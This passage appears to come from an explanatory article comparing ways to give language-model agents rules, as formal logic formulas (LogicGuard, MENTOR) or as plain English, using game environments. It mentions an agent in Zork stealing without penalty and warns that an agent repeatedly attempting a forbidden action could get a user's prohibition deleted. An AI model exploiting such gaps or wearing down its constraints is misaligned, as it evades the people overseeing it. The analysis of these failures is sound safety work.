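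The result is encouraging, but it covers only one domain, one small agent, and customers who were not trying to break the rules. A missing or vacuous rule would matter most with a hostile customer, and a test in which the agent never attempts a forbidden refund provides no evidence about whether the refund rule works. Measuring utility on ordinary tasks is a better way to find rules that are too strict than rules that are too weak.

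The developer of a text-based game could use either method for standing rules, such as the ban on dropping things. For a recipe, a long exchange between three models would interrupt the game, and a parser is faster and more reliable in TextWorld.

### Learning rules from past play

*LogicGuard* avoids translation by having a language model derive rules from experience. One model, the actor, plays. After the game, another model, the critic, reads the record and proposes formulas of a single type:

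```
ALWAYS (condition IMPLIES NEXT (an action is required or forbidden))
```

In Minecraft, one rule forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the player already has one. The critic looks for actions that the game rejected or that wasted time, and for situations where the existing rules left no legal move. It may propose a rule only if the rule's condition occurred in the recorded play. This prevents rules whose condition is impossible, if the labels in the record are correct.

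LogicGuard also has two ways to recover from over-strict rules. If the rules together forbid every action, it falls back to a minimal hand-written set, and the critic later relaxes whatever caused the deadlock. This would free the agent stuck with a knife and an uncut carrot. If the same rule blocks the actor too often, LogicGuard deletes the rule. That is sensible for a rule the critic guessed but dangerous for a user's prohibition, because an agent that kept trying to drop things would eventually be allowed to.

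On 100 simulated household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. The critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. The average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, but each version was run only five times.

In both environments, the learned rules applied to tasks that the critic had already seen. Cooking games, however, change recipes between games. If a game ended because the player fried a potato that should have been roasted, a critic might produce a rule that potatoes must never be fried, which would make the next recipe impossible if it called for fried potatoes. The rule would be wrong even without a translation error, since it was not translated from English.

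The most common failure in the household tasks came from the propositions. LogicGuard treated every object as distinct, so a goal such as putting four plates into four boxes, one in each, had 24 acceptable outcomes. The critic had difficulty writing a formula that covered them all. Writing formulas was easier in Minecraft, where the researchers designed the propositions by hand.

### Leaving the rules in English

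Giving the agent its rules in plain text avoids translating them into formulas. Nobody has to choose between UNTIL and WEAK UNTIL, and a capable model would probably not interpret an instruction not to open the fridge until it has the knife as a requirement to pick up the knife. It can also apply general knowledge that no rule mentions. Tuli and colleagues note that in Zork an agent can break into a house and steal what it needs without losing any points. A formula would prevent this only if someone had thought to forbid it.

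An agent given plain-text rules must still interpret them on every move. It might read "examine it on the next step" correctly after taking the potato but forget it after taking the carrot. A wrong formula fails the same way every time, which makes it more damaging while it is in use, because retrying won't help, but also easier to find and fix. A developer can run the formula on test plays before the game starts, and one correction fixes it for every later game. Testing a plain-text rule means running the agent many times, and the results may not hold when the model or the rest of the prompt changes.

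An agent that follows plain-text instructions can make mistakes similar to labelling errors. If it wrongly believes it has chopped the potato, it will break the ordering rule however clearly the user wrote it. But it can reconsider when the game's next message mentions a whole potato, whereas progression would already have deleted the clause after the same mistake.

MENTOR stores each formula with the original sentence from the manual and shows the agent that sentence when it blocks a call. In the kitchen, an agent that could not take a potato would see that the rule was about examining items after taking them. The agent could not override the block, but a person reading the log would see the English rule beside the blocked command, which is often enough to spot the missing NEXT.
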